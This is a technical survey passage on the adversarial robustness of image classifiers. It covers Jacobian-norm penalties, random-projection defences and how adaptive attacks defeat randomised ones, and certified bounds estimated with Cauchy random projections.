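The Frobenius norm limits the slope in every direction, including the attacker's, so penalising it does constrain attacks, but the limit is too loose. Hoffman and colleagues measured a norm of 4.0 for DDNet. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, and the linear limit then allows the lead of the correct class to change by about $\sqrt2\times4.0\times1.74\approx9.8$. For a random perturbation of the same length, the typical change is at most 0.18. A network can therefore look flat in nearly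 every direction and still be steep enough in the attacker's direction for an attack to succeed.

Lin and colleagues also tried a variant of the penalty that uses the same random projections but weights each row of the Jacobian by the predicted probability of its class. On CIFAR-10, this variant made ResNet-18 the flattest of all the networks by their measure, but its accuracy under attack was only 11.1%, lower than with the plain Jacobian penalty.

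Penalties on the input gradient have done better elsewhere, without random projections. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) estimates the size of the gradient from differences in the loss between nearby points, which avoids double backpropagation, and reports training robust ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics processors. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports good robustness on ImageNet for a Swin Transformer, a more modern network, at 60% of the cost of 3-step PGD training. The poor results on CIFAR-10 may therefore owe something to the networks or to the particular penalty. (Other methods penalise gradients on randomly projected images.)

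### The estimators in 2026

Most of the 2026 papers above use the estimators to stabilise simulations or to train image generators, and don't test attacks. Walker and colleagues come closer to the original purpose by asking why ordinary training leaves a network more sensitive than it has to be. If a network has no bias terms and is linear in the region around a training image $x$, then $f(x)=Jx$, and any part of $J$ that responds only to directions perpendicular to $x$ has no effect on the output at $x$. The ordinary loss therefore doesn't penalise that part, even though an attacker can use it, but a penalty on the Jacobian norm removes it.

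They prove that if the Jacobian norm and the bias terms are bounded, and the network can fit each training example independently, the loss is lowest for networks whose Jacobian at each training image responds only to changes along that image. Such a Jacobian has only one nonzero singular value, and the estimate from a single random projection is noisiest in that case. Even so, a single output-side projection gave the best robustness when they compared several penalties and numbers of projections on MNIST. The penalty also shortened the long delay some networks show between fitting the training data and doing well on new data, from 2,070 epochs to 329 in one MNIST experiment.

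In another experiment, Walker and colleagues combined the penalty with PGD training on 1,000 MNIST images. The Jacobian norms still grew during training when the penalty was weak, but fell to zero when it was very strong. Accuracy then collapsed, because a network with a constant output is perfectly robust but cannot distinguish between classes.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses this identity, to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have large Jacobians. For any fixed vector of random signs $r$, the product $Jr$ is large with high probability over the weights. So for most choices of the weights, $Jr$ is large for at least half of all sign vectors. The average of $\|Jr\|^2$ over sign vectors, which equals $\|J\|_F^2$, is then large too. Such networks are therefore normally sensitive before training, and making them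 robust requires reducing that sensitivity.

### What a penalty at single points leaves open

The Jacobian describes the network at one point, while an attacker can go anywhere in the ball. Suppose that at distance $t$ from an image, in the worst direction, the lead of the correct class is

$$2-0.1\,t-50\,t^2.$$

The slope at the image is only 0.1, so under the linear approximation an attacker has to move a distance of 20 to bring the lead to zero. With the quadratic term included, the lead reaches zero at a distance of 0.2. A penalty on the slope at $t=0$ does not reduce that term.

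This problem is more abrupt in networks of piecewise linear units, which include most image classifiers. Their Jacobian is constant within each linear region and jumps at the border, so a small Jacobian in one region does not imply a small one in the next. Varga and colleagues point out that the penalty provides no gradient for the biases in such networks, although the biases help determine where the borders lie. They saw no training problems that they could attribute to the jumps.

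They also considered the objection that a network could satisfy the penalty by being flat at the training points and steep everywhere else. They trained a network on 100 noisy samples of $\sin(5x)$ and found that the penalty made the whole curve smoother, including between the samples. A well-chosen penalty strength reduced the error by a factor of ten. They confirmed that the network could fit a staircase that is flat at every sample by training it on one, but ordinary training with the penalty did not produce it. This is encouraging, but 100 points cover a line far more densely than 50,000 images cover a space of 3,072 dimensions, and an attacker looks for the places where the smoothness fails.

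Even at the point itself, the penalty differs from the worst case because the Frobenius norm counts every change in the logits, including changes that increase the lead of the correct class. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* penalises a different measure of sensitivity, but likewise concedes that its objective matches adversarial training only where the directions that the network amplifies are also those that raise the loss.

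Varga and colleagues note that $\|vJ\|$ never exceeds the largest singular value of the Jacobian $J$ when $v$ has length 1, so a single random draw can underestimate the network's worst-case sensitivity at a point but never overestimate it. Computing the exact Jacobian of a trained CIFAR-10 network at a test image takes ten backward passes. Even the exact Jacobian would not certify robustness over a ball of finite size, so the lack of a certificate does not come from the randomness. A certificate needs a bound on the network's sensitivity at every point of the ball. Proof methods derive this bound from the weights layer by layer, sometimes using random projections to estimate the sums involved.

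## Projecting the images or the filters

Random matrices can also change what a network computes, either by scrambling the input images or by replacing some of its filters. This is meant to make perturbations designed for another network ineffective, and it often does if the attacker ignores the matrix. Several papers report high accuracy under attack for such networks, but most of their tests used perturbations designed for another network or for random numbers that the defence had since replaced.

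### Training on projected copies

In 2016, Nguyen, Erfani and colleagues, in *Training Robust Models Using Random Projection*, used random projections to enlarge the training set. Before training, they draw square random matrices $P_1,\dots,P_p$, so a projected MNIST image still has 784 values. They set $P_1$ to the identity to keep the original images in the set. A single network trains on all $p$ versions of every image, with one extra input that identifies the matrix. To classify a new image, the method averages the network's outputs over the same matrices:

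$$f_{\mathrm{RP}}(x)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}f(xP_i).$$

On clean MNIST images, this lowered the error rate from about 1.75% to 1.4%. Dropout, a standard method that switches off random units during training, did the same. Training took about three times as long with 10 matrices and five times as long with 20, which is roughly as long as PGD training with two to four steps.

For the robustness test, they trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set. They took one gradient step on the first network, scaled it to a fixed share of the image's Euclidean length, and gave the perturbed images to the second network. With a step of 20% of the length, the error rates were:

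| Network | Error on perturbed images |
|---|---|
| First network, the target of the attack | 75.5% |
| Second network, no regularisation | 54.4% |
| Ten separate networks, one for each projection | 50.7% |
| Second network, dropout | 42.6% |
| Second network, 10 projections | 32.8% |
| Second network, 20 projections | 30.4% |

Random perturbations of the same length left every error rate below 3%. Ten separate networks, each trained on its own projection, did little better than one undefended network. The benefit therefore seems to come from making one set of weights work for all the projections.

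Projected copies helped classifiers built from decision trees even more. The same perturbations gave a random forest an error rate of 68.0%, which fell to 21.6% with one projection and 17.0% with ten. Trees may be a special case, though, because each split tests a single pixel against a threshold, and a tiny change to a blank background pixel can push it past the threshold. The paper doesn't report how the trees performed under random noise, which would have shown whether the projections protect against attacks in particular.

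Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows neither the network's weights nor its training data. The matrices stay fixed, so an attacker who had them could differentiate $f_{\mathrm{RP}}$ like any other function. The method also suits only networks without convolutions, because mixing all the pixels destroys the relation between neighbouring pixels that convolutional networks use.

### RP-Ensemble and RP-Regularizer

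Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi (2021), in *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness*, proposed two methods that use projected images and need no attack during training. RP-Ensemble starts from a finished classifier. It draws $p$ random matrices $R_1,\dots,R_p$, each with $m$ rows and $d$ columns and with entries from a bell curve of variance $1/m$. For every matrix it trains a new classifier on the projected images $R_jx$. The prediction is the class with the highest total probability,

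$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_c\Big(q_0(c\mid x)+\sum_{j=1}^{p}q_j(c\mid R_jx)\Big),$$

where $q_0$ is the output of the original classifier and $q_j$ that of the classifier for the $j$-th projection. The new classifiers don't depend on one another, so they can train in parallel. Training then takes about as long as for the original network, although the total work grows with $p$.

RP-Regularizer trains a single network and adds $\lambda$ times a penalty to the loss. Write $g(x)$ for the input gradient at the image $x$, and $R^{\dagger}$ for the pseudo-inverse of $R$, the matrix that maps a projected image back to $d$ dimensions as faithfully as possible. The two versions of the penalty are

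$$\mathcal R_1=\mathbb E\,\big\|g(R^{\dagger}Rx)\big\|_2^2,\qquad \mathcal R_2=\mathbb E\,\big\|R\,g(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

with averages over the images and the random matrices. Version 1 measures the gradient at an image that has gone through the projection and back. Version 2 measures it at the original image and then projects the gradient.

The tests used convolutional networks and a perturbation limit of 0.3. Besides FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, they included DeepFool, which steps repeatedly towards the nearest decision boundary until it has just crossed it. The appendix gives these accuracies for MNIST:

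| MNIST | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 34.8% | 29.0% |
| Trained on PGD images | 99.1% | 44.6% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| RP-Ensemble, 15 projections to 8 × 8 | 97.5% | 64.8% | 60.3% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| RP-Ensemble, 6 projections to 20 × 20 | 98.5% | 54.4% | 50.0% | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| RP-Regularizer, version 1, $\lambda=0.5$ | 97.5% | 69.1% | 52.4% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
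| RP-Regularizer, version 2, $\lambda=0.6$ | 97.7% | 65.3% | 45.8% | 93.5% | 90.7% |

The two RP-Regularizer rows show the best result from three penalty strengths for each version. Under PGD, version 1 scored 39.0%, 52.4% and 42.6% as $\lambda$ rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and version 2 scored 42.4%, 36.3% and 45.8%. Those swings have no pattern and look like chance variation between training runs.

For CIFAR-10 the appendix covers only two attacks. (Its caption for the RP-Regularizer results says MNIST, but the ordinary network listed there is the CIFAR-10 one.)

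| CIFAR-10 | Clean | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.5% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained on Carlini-Wagner images | 83.4% | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| RP-Ensemble, 3 projections to 4 × 4 | 67.9% | 58.5% | 48.5% |
| RP-Ensemble, 12 projections to 8 × 8 | 63.0% | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| RP-Regularizer, version 1 | 56.5% | 55.2% | 54.3% |
| RP-Regularizer, version 2 | 57.1% | 57.9% | 56.5% |

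### What the penalty computes

Version 1 changes the images a great deal, because $R^{\dagger}R$ keeps on average only a fraction $m/d$ of an image's squared norm. Carbone and colleagues illustrate the method with 25 by 25 projections of MNIST digits, which have 625 dimensions out of 784 and so remove about 20% of the squared norm, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points between draws. The restored image then differs from the original by 45% of the original's norm, more than twice the largest perturbation that Nguyen and colleagues tested. In training, the side of the projected image varied between 15 and 25, and a side of 15 removes 71% of the squared norm. On CIFAR-10 the sides were between 5 and 10, which leaves less than 10% of the squared norm.

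Measuring the gradient away from the training images can make sense, because a penalty at the images alone doesn't constrain the gradient elsewhere in the ball. But version 1 measures it at random points, which an attacker is unlikely to choose.

The paper presents the two versions as equivalent in the limit of large $m$, arguing that the projection then leaves an image almost unchanged. It bounds the probability that the projection removes more than a share $\tau$ of the squared norm by $(1-\tau/\pi)^m$. For $\tau=0.1$ and $m=625$, this bound is about two in a billion, but the projection removes close to 20% in nearly every draw. The proof treats the angle between the image and a random direction as uniformly distributed, but in 784 dimensions the angle is nearly always close to 90 degrees. The image stays almost unchanged only if $m$ approaches $d$, and then the projection has little effect.

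A random projection preserves squared length on average, so version 2 is an ordinary penalty on the input gradient with noise added. The noise is small on MNIST, with a standard deviation of at most 9% of the true value. But computing $R\,g$ requires the full gradient $g$, and computing the length of $g$ directly then takes almost no extra computation, so the projection saves no work. In the Jacobian estimator, the random vector does save work because it enters before the backward pass and replaces $C$ passes with one.

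Version 1 takes even more computation, because every projection needs its own forward and backward pass as well as a pseudo-inverse. On MNIST the method used two to eight projections per training step. Carbone and colleagues list reducing the computation as future work.

### Attacks meant for another network

Carbone and colleagues computed every perturbation on the ordinary network, then tested the defended networks on the same perturbed images. The results therefore measure transfer, which is how well perturbations designed for one network work on another. Transfer matters in practice when the attacker has no access to the target network. But a network that withstands perturbations designed for another network can still be fooled by equally small ones designed for it.

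On CIFAR-10, version 2 of RP-Regularizer classified slightly more images correctly after the DeepFool attack than before it, so the attack did not reduce its accuracy. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the shortest perturbation that crosses the ordinary network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. This would explain why the defended MNIST networks scored above 90% against both attacks but much lower against FGSM and PGD, which use the whole perturbation budget. Carbone and colleagues suggest instead that RP-Regularizer is more robust to attacks that keep the perturbation small.

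The comparison with adversarial training has the same weakness. The adversarially trained networks learned from perturbed images generated using the ordinary network, without a new search at every step, so their 99.0% accuracy under PGD was measured on the kind of image they had trained on.

Carbone and colleagues report no control using a second undefended network, so it's impossible to tell how much of their improvement came from the projections. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, moving the perturbations to an unregularised network with a different architecture and different training data cut the error rate from 75.5% to 54.4%, even though that network had no defence.

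The ensemble's results fit this reading. The attack fools the original classifier, which casts one of four votes with 3 projections and one of thirteen with 12. With more projections on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell and accuracy under attack rose until they almost met, as expected if the attack barely affected the new classifiers and their votes outweighed the original's.

An attacker who knows the matrices could do far more, because the guarantee on distances doesn't cover perturbations chosen to suit a particular matrix. For a projection from 784 to 64 dimensions, standard results on random matrices imply that every perturbation in the span of the matrix's rows grows by a factor of about 2.5 to 4.5, while the distances between images stay roughly the same. A known projection can therefore make a classifier easier to attack. With several projections, the attacker has to divide the perturbation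 budget among them, and it would take an experiment to measure the effect.

### Random projection filters

In *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (2023), Dong and Xu move the projection inside the network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the values it covers. Dong and Xu draw the weights of some filters from a bell curve instead of training them, and draw new weights for every attack and every prediction. In their ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, 48 of the 64 filters in the first layer are random.

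They extend the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma to such layers. The layer approximately preserves the dot product of two inputs if it has enough random filters and the trained filters have small weights, so they also increase the weight decay on the trained filters. The theorem helps explain why the rest of the network can learn from a first layer that keeps changing, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can do.

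The robustness comes from adversarial training and from the changing filters. A training step consists of the following:

1. Draw random filters.
2. Run 10-step PGD against the network with these filters.
3. Draw new random filters.
4. Update the trained weights on the perturbed images.

This takes about 11 units of compute, the same as ordinary 10-step PGD training, so the random filters don't replace any of the search. They are an addition to it, and Dong and Xu compared them with noise inside the network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they report:

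| PGD training with | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | DeepFool | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no randomness | 81.8% | 52.2% | 0.4% | 47.7% |
| added noise | 81.2% | 57.6% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| multiplied noise | 83.2% | 59.5% | 78.3% | 63.8% |
| random filters | 83.8% | 61.3% | 79.4% | 64.4% |

With a larger network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.7%, compared with 52.2% without randomness. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 39.2% to 55.4%. Accuracy depended on the number and position of the random filters. Making the whole first layer random lowered clean accuracy to 73.6%, and moving the random filters to the fourteenth layer lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.1%, about the same as with no random filters.

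The table's AutoAttack and DeepFool columns should make a reader suspicious. AutoAttack, normally the stronger test, found more errors than PGD in the network without randomness but fewer in all three randomised networks. DeepFool, which pushes an image only just across the boundary, defeated the ordinary network almost completely but had little effect on the one with random filters. New filters shift the boundary a little, so an image that was barely on the wrong side can easily end up back on the right side. This protects against an attack that stops at the boundary, but not necessarily against one that goes well past it.

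Dong and Xu also ran PGD with up to 100 steps and found that the randomised networks lost hardly any accuracy as the number of steps grew. They take this as evidence that the defence works. It may also mean that the extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to filters that the network no longer uses when it classifies the image.

### Fixed filters and medical images

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, removed the randomness at test time. They trained 11 networks, each with its own random filters drawn once at the start, and took a majority vote. They compared this with a majority vote over 30 fresh draws of the filters in a single network trained by Dong and Xu's method. The fixed filters were slightly more accurate in all three tests, with 86.0% versus 85.8% on clean images, 63.0% versus 62.5% under PGD, and 67.0% versus 65.9% under AutoAttack.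 Training the 11 networks takes 11 complete runs of PGD training.

Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that a majority vote over enough fixed draws is about as robust as the randomised classifier it came from. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations available to the attacker, and an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8 has up to $17^{3072}$ of them. If the randomised classifier is wrong on at most 40% of draws for any perturbation of a given image, the theorem requires 87 million draws for a 1% chance of failure, and even the tighter calculation in its proof requires about 436,000. The theorem also concerns one trained classifier with many draws, whereas the experiment trained a new network for each draw, as they acknowledge. The vote of 11 networks therefore has no guarantee, unlike certain votes over noisy copies of an image, which come with a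 certificate.

The vote is deterministic, which helps the evaluator. Yet AutoAttack again found fewer errors than 20-step PGD, and changing filters cannot be the reason here. A majority vote has no useful gradient, so the attacks must have worked on a substitute, which may have been a poor one.

*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) uses random filters throughout the robust version of a network that combines several kinds of medical image. It also adds random noise to the network's attention layers, which weight the features by importance. On a collection of skin-lesion images, the network kept 65.6% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255, compared with 59.5% using Dong and Xu's method and 0% without any defence. Random filters alone gave 60.7%, and attention noise alone 48.3%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, the full defence reached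 90.5%, against 80.8% for Dong and Xu's method.

The attacks were probably too weak to support these numbers. The defence draws new noise after the attack finishes, as in Dong and Xu's tests. Dhar and colleagues also report a PGD step size of 10/255, more than twice the budget, so every step moves each pixel to one end of its allowed range and the attack cannot make fine adjustments. They ran AutoAttack only on a separate network and transferred the perturbed images to the defended one.

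### Averaging over the randomness

An adaptive attack on a randomised network looks for a perturbation that works for most draws. If $\omega$ stands for the random numbers that the defence uses, the attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E_{\omega}\,L(x+\delta,y;\omega),\qquad\text{with the gradient estimated by}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{\delta}L(x+\delta,y;\omega_i).$$

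In an attack known as expectation over transformation, the attacker draws $n$ sets of random numbers at every step, computes a gradient for each and follows the average. Averaging mostly cancels the parts of the gradient specific to a single draw and keeps the part common to all of them. With $n=10$, the attack takes ten times as much computation as ordinary PGD. Dong and Xu's main text reports no attack of this kind.

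Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that averaging alone may still not be enough. They studied defences that randomly transform an image several times, for example by blurring, cropping or recolouring it, and average the predictions. One of these, BaRT, had reportedly been 24 times as accurate under attack as adversarial training. Some of its transformations have no usable gradient, and the original evaluation used gradients from small networks trained to imitate the transformations. In a reimplementation on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, that attack left 52.3% accuracy. Using the exact gradients wherever they exist reduced accuracy to 25.2%.

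They then built the strongest defence of this type they could, using only transformations with exact gradients and an automatic search for the best settings, and attacked it in several ways:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with averaged gradients | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| PGD with averaged gradients | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Their improved attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

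The improved attack succeeds because its gradient estimates are less noisy. For a well-behaved problem, the error of such a search after $T$ steps is of order $1/T+\sigma/\sqrt T$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the gradient estimates. Sitawarin and colleagues reduced this spread by averaging the network's scores before computing the loss and by giving more weight to gradients passing through the network's shortcut connections. They also combined several momentum terms, which carry over information from earlier steps. Accuracy under this attack levels off only after more than a thousand steps.

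AutoAttack did worse than plain PGD here too. It usually stops working on an image after the first misclassification, but a randomised network may misclassify an image on one random draw and often classifies it correctly on the next. This probably explains the odd AutoAttack column in Dong and Xu's results, in which case their 64.4% is likely too high. It is hard to say by how much, because their networks also had adversarial training. When Sitawarin and colleagues added adversarial training to their defence, using 50 steps of the improved attack, its accuracy rose to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 and only 8.7% on Imagenette. Deterministic PGD training reached 45.3% and 37.1%.

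These results suggest that randomness also causes problems during training. Noisy gradients weaken the attack that produces the training images, and a network trained on weak attacks doesn't become very robust. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that a thousand steps per update might be enough on Imagenette, but that was too much computation for them to try.

All these figures also assume the attacker gets one attempt per image. An attacker who can resubmit the same image gets a new random draw each time. If a perturbation works on 30% of draws, it has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

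### When the average points the wrong way

For some randomised defences, the averaged loss is the wrong target for an attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) examines defences that keep a few networks and pick one at random for each prediction. Suppose a defence picks between two linear classifiers with equal probability, and the $\ell_2$ budget is 1. One classifier fails when the first coordinate moves by 0.9, and the other fails when the second coordinate does. The average gradient points along the diagonal, so an attack that follows it moves each coordinate by 0.71 and fools neither. Moving only the first coordinate, by the full 1, would fool one classifier and make half of all predictions wrong.

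Their own attack goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the most likely. For each, it tries a step towards that network's nearest boundary and keeps it if the expected accuracy doesn't rise. For linear classifiers with two classes, they prove that if all the classifiers are right on the original input, this attack finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists, which PGD on the averaged loss isn't guaranteed to do.

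They tested the new attack on pairs in which the first network had ordinary PGD training and the second trained on perturbations of the first. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, the first network alone had 45.7% accuracy under PGD. The random pair seemed much better, at 61.1%, when PGD used the averaged loss. Under the new attack it had only 40.7%, so adding the second network had made the defence worse. The same happened on all four datasets in the paper. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the single network had 24.3%, while the pair had 35.9% under PGD and 19.5% under the new attack.

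A more intensive PGD attack would not have revealed the problem. With ten random restarts, Dbouk and Shanbhag measured 63.0% for the CIFAR-10 pair, slightly more than without restarts, because a perturbation with a higher average loss can fool fewer of the networks. The 11 networks of Ahmadi and colleagues might have a similar weakness. Their vote fails if six networks agree on the same wrong class, so an attacker could target only the six that are easiest to fool.

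## Estimating certified bounds with random projections

Even the strongest known attack may not be the strongest possible. Certified training avoids this uncertainty by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and in its original form it uses no attacks. The early bounds for deep networks took hundreds of times as much computation as ordinary training, mostly because they required the $\ell_1$ norms of a very large number of long vectors. Random projections can estimate these norms during training, and an exact calculation on the finished network then proves the bound.

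### An upper bound in place of an attack

PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it can miss successful attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), a network still classified a handwritten eight correctly after PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify it as a two. Training against PGD can leave such perturbations in place. Training can instead lower an upper bound, which the worst-case loss can never exceed.

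For a classifier, it is enough to bound the lead of the correct class $y$ over every other class. Let $J_c(x)$ be a number that the lead over class $c$ cannot fall below, whatever the perturbation within the budget. If $J_c(x)$ is positive for every $c$, no perturbation changes the prediction, and the image has a certificate. The usual loss depends only on the leads and falls as they grow, so inserting the bounds in place of the actual leads gives

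$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\sum_{c\ne y}e^{-J_c(x)}\Big).$$

The right-hand side can be too high because each $J_c$ may lie below the true minimum, and because the formula allows a different worst perturbation for every class, whereas an attacker must choose a single one. The right-hand side is still differentiable in the weights, so training can minimise it like any other loss.

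### The dual network

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, showed how to compute such a bound for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the input of one unit is known to lie between $\ell$ and $u$ for every allowed perturbation. If both are positive, the unit passes its input on unchanged, and if both are negative, it always outputs zero. Only an unstable unit, with $\ell<0<u$, is difficult to handle. Wong and Kolter replace its bent graph with the triangle that encloses it, whose upper edge runs from $(\ell,0)$ to $(u,u)$ with slope $u/(u-\ell)$. For $\ell=-1$ and $u=3$, the slope is 0.75, and the triangle allows an output of up to 0.75 at an input of zero, where the real output is zero.

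With every unstable unit replaced in this way, finding the smallest possible lead is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Solving one for every image and class would take far too long. But every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which any admissible solution, however crude, gives a valid bound on the first. Wong and Kolter showed that a solution of the dual comes from one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network, the dual network. The pass starts from the negative of the lead's weights ($-1$ for the correct class, $+1$ for class $c$). It multiplies by the transposed weight matrices, and scales the value at each hidden unit by 1 if the unit is always on, 0 if it is always off, and $u/(u-\ell)$ if it is unstable. Write $\nu_i$ for the resulting vector at layer $i$, with $\nu_1$ at the input, $b_i$ for the biases and $\mathcal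 I_i$ for the unstable units. The bound is

$$J_c(x)=-\nu_1^{\top}x-\sum_i\nu_{i+1}^{\top}b_i\;-\;\varepsilon\,\|\nu_1\|_1\;-\;\sum_i\sum_{j\in\mathcal I_i}|\ell_{ij}|\,\max(\nu_{ij},0).$$

The first two terms together are the modified network's lead on the unperturbed image. The third is the most that a perturbation can reduce that lead. It uses the $\ell_1$ norm because the budget is in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, as in the approximation $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$ for a linear loss. The last term is the further reduction due to the triangles.

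In this example, a network has two inputs, both equal to 0.5, and the budget is 0.1. The hidden units compute $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=x_1-x_2+1$, which stay positive for every allowed perturbation. The lead is $h_1-h_2+0.3$, which equals 0.3 at the unperturbed input. The backward pass gives $\nu_1=(0,-2)$ because the effects of $x_1$ through the two hidden units cancel. The bound is therefore $0.3-0.1\times2=0.1$, which is positive, so the input is certified. The bound is exact here because the lead equals $2x_2-0.7$ and $x_2$ cannot go below 0.4.

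### Where the quadratic cost comes from

Computing the leads takes only one backward pass per class. Most of the computation goes into finding $\ell$ and $u$ for the hidden units, which the bound needs as inputs. Wong and Kolter get them from the same formula by treating each hidden unit as an output. They work through the network layer by layer because the slopes in one layer have to be fixed before the bounds for the next can be computed.

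Every hidden unit then has its own $\nu_1$, with one entry for each input coordinate, and its own entry for every unstable unit in earlier layers. For the biases, a single vector sent through the dual network sums the contributions for all units at once. Computing an $\ell_1$ norm, however, requires the absolute value of each entry, so the entries have to be available separately. Wong and Kolter obtain them by sending an identity matrix through the network, which adds one example per input coordinate, plus one for every unstable unit. Both the number of examples and the work per example grow with the size of the network, so the total work grows with the square of that size. In the largest CIFAR-10 network the method was later used on, with 107,496 hidden units and 3,072 input coordinates, the norms $\|\nu_1\|_1$ alone involve 330 million entries per image. Training also has to keep these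 entries in memory for the weight update.

Their small MNIST network took about five hours to train on one graphics processor, which they estimated was two to three orders of magnitude more than ordinary training takes. The network had a certified robust error of 5.82% at a budget of 0.1, and PGD found errors on 4.11% of the test images. They named random projections as one possible way to handle larger inputs.

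### Cauchy projections and the median

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, followed this up. The random signs and bell-curve draws of the earlier methods would measure the wrong thing here, because they estimate Euclidean length. An $\ell_1$ norm needs numbers from the Cauchy distribution, which has the density

$$\frac1\pi\,\frac{s}{x^2+s^2}$$

for a scale $s$. It looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails: about one draw in 16 is more than ten times the scale.

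Take the vector $(3,-4)$, whose $\ell_1$ norm is 7, and two independent Cauchy numbers $X_1$ and $X_2$ of scale 1. The projection is $3X_1-4X_2$. To find its distribution, use the characteristic function, the average of $e^{itX}$, which identifies a distribution uniquely and turns sums of independent numbers into products. For a Cauchy number of scale $s$ it is $e^{-s|t|}$, so

$$\mathbb E\,e^{it(3X_1-4X_2)}=e^{-3|t|}\,e^{-4|t|}=e^{-7|t|}.$$

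The projection again follows a Cauchy distribution. Its scale is $|3|+|-4|=7$ because the scales add, and the minus sign has no effect because the distribution is symmetric. With Gaussian draws, the variances would add instead, giving $9+16=25$ and a standard deviation of 5, the Euclidean length.

It remains to read the scale off a handful of draws. Averaging their absolute values fails because the tails are so heavy that the expected absolute value is infinite. The median works, since half of all draws have an absolute value below the scale:

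$$P(|X|\le s)=\frac2\pi\arctan(1)=\frac12.$$

Suppose five draws of $(X_1,X_2)$ are $(0.4,-1.5)$, $(2,0.3)$, $(-12,1.1)$, $(0.2,0.7)$ and $(-0.9,1.3)$. The projections of $(3,-4)$ have absolute values 7.2, 4.8, 40.4, 2.2 and 7.9. Their median is 7.2, close to the correct value of 7, but the large third draw raises their average to 12.5.

Li, Hastie and Church derived the accuracy of the median estimate in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l1*. When the number of draws $r$ is large, the standard deviation of the median is $\pi/(2\sqrt r)$ times the true norm, or 22% of the norm for 50 draws, regardless of the vector's dimension. With few draws, the median is also too high on average, by about 12% for 11 draws and 2.5% for 51. Li and colleagues give a correction for this bias and recommend the geometric mean as more accurate for small samples.

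The savings come from the fact that the dual network is linear once its slopes are fixed. A Cauchy vector sent forward from the input arrives at every hidden unit as the projection of that unit's own $\nu_1$. The same $r$ vectors therefore serve all the units in a layer, and nobody has to form the separate entries. For each layer in turn, Wong and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Send $r$ Cauchy vectors from the input to the layer, and take the median absolute value at every unit as the estimate of $\|\nu_1\|_1$.
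2. Split the term for the triangles into an $\ell_1$ norm and a plain sum, using $\max(\nu,0)=\tfrac12(|\nu|+\nu)$. Estimate the norm with $r$ further Cauchy vectors that start at the unstable units, weighted by $|\ell_{ij}|$, and compute the sum exactly with one additional vector.
3. Combine the terms into $\ell$ and $u$ for every unit of the layer, which fixes the slopes for the next one.

(The main text of the paper appears to set the weights in the second step to zero for exactly the units that should count. The derivation in its appendix has them the right way round.)

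With $r$ fixed, computation and memory grow only linearly with the number of units. The backward pass also saves memory because the gradient flows only through the median draw. But the method still requires more computation than an attack search. With 50 projections, it adds at least 50 vectors per image, plus another 51 for each hidden layer with unstable units, while adversarial training with 7-step PGD takes 8 forward-backward passes per image.

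### An estimate for training, a proof afterwards

The loss this procedure minimises is not an upper bound. Half of all Cauchy draws have an absolute value below the true scale, so the median of an odd number of these absolute values is too low exactly half the time. An underestimated norm makes the interval from $\ell$ to $u$ too narrow, and the procedure may treat a unit that a perturbation could switch off as always on. Errors in an early layer carry over to all the later ones. A positive estimate of $J_c(x)$ therefore proves nothing about the image.

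Such errors matter little in training because every step draws new vectors, as with the random estimate of the Jacobian norm. After training, Wong and colleagues compute the bound exactly for every test image. The work still grows with the square of the network's size, but it is done only once per image instead of in every epoch, and it needs much less memory because no gradients are stored.

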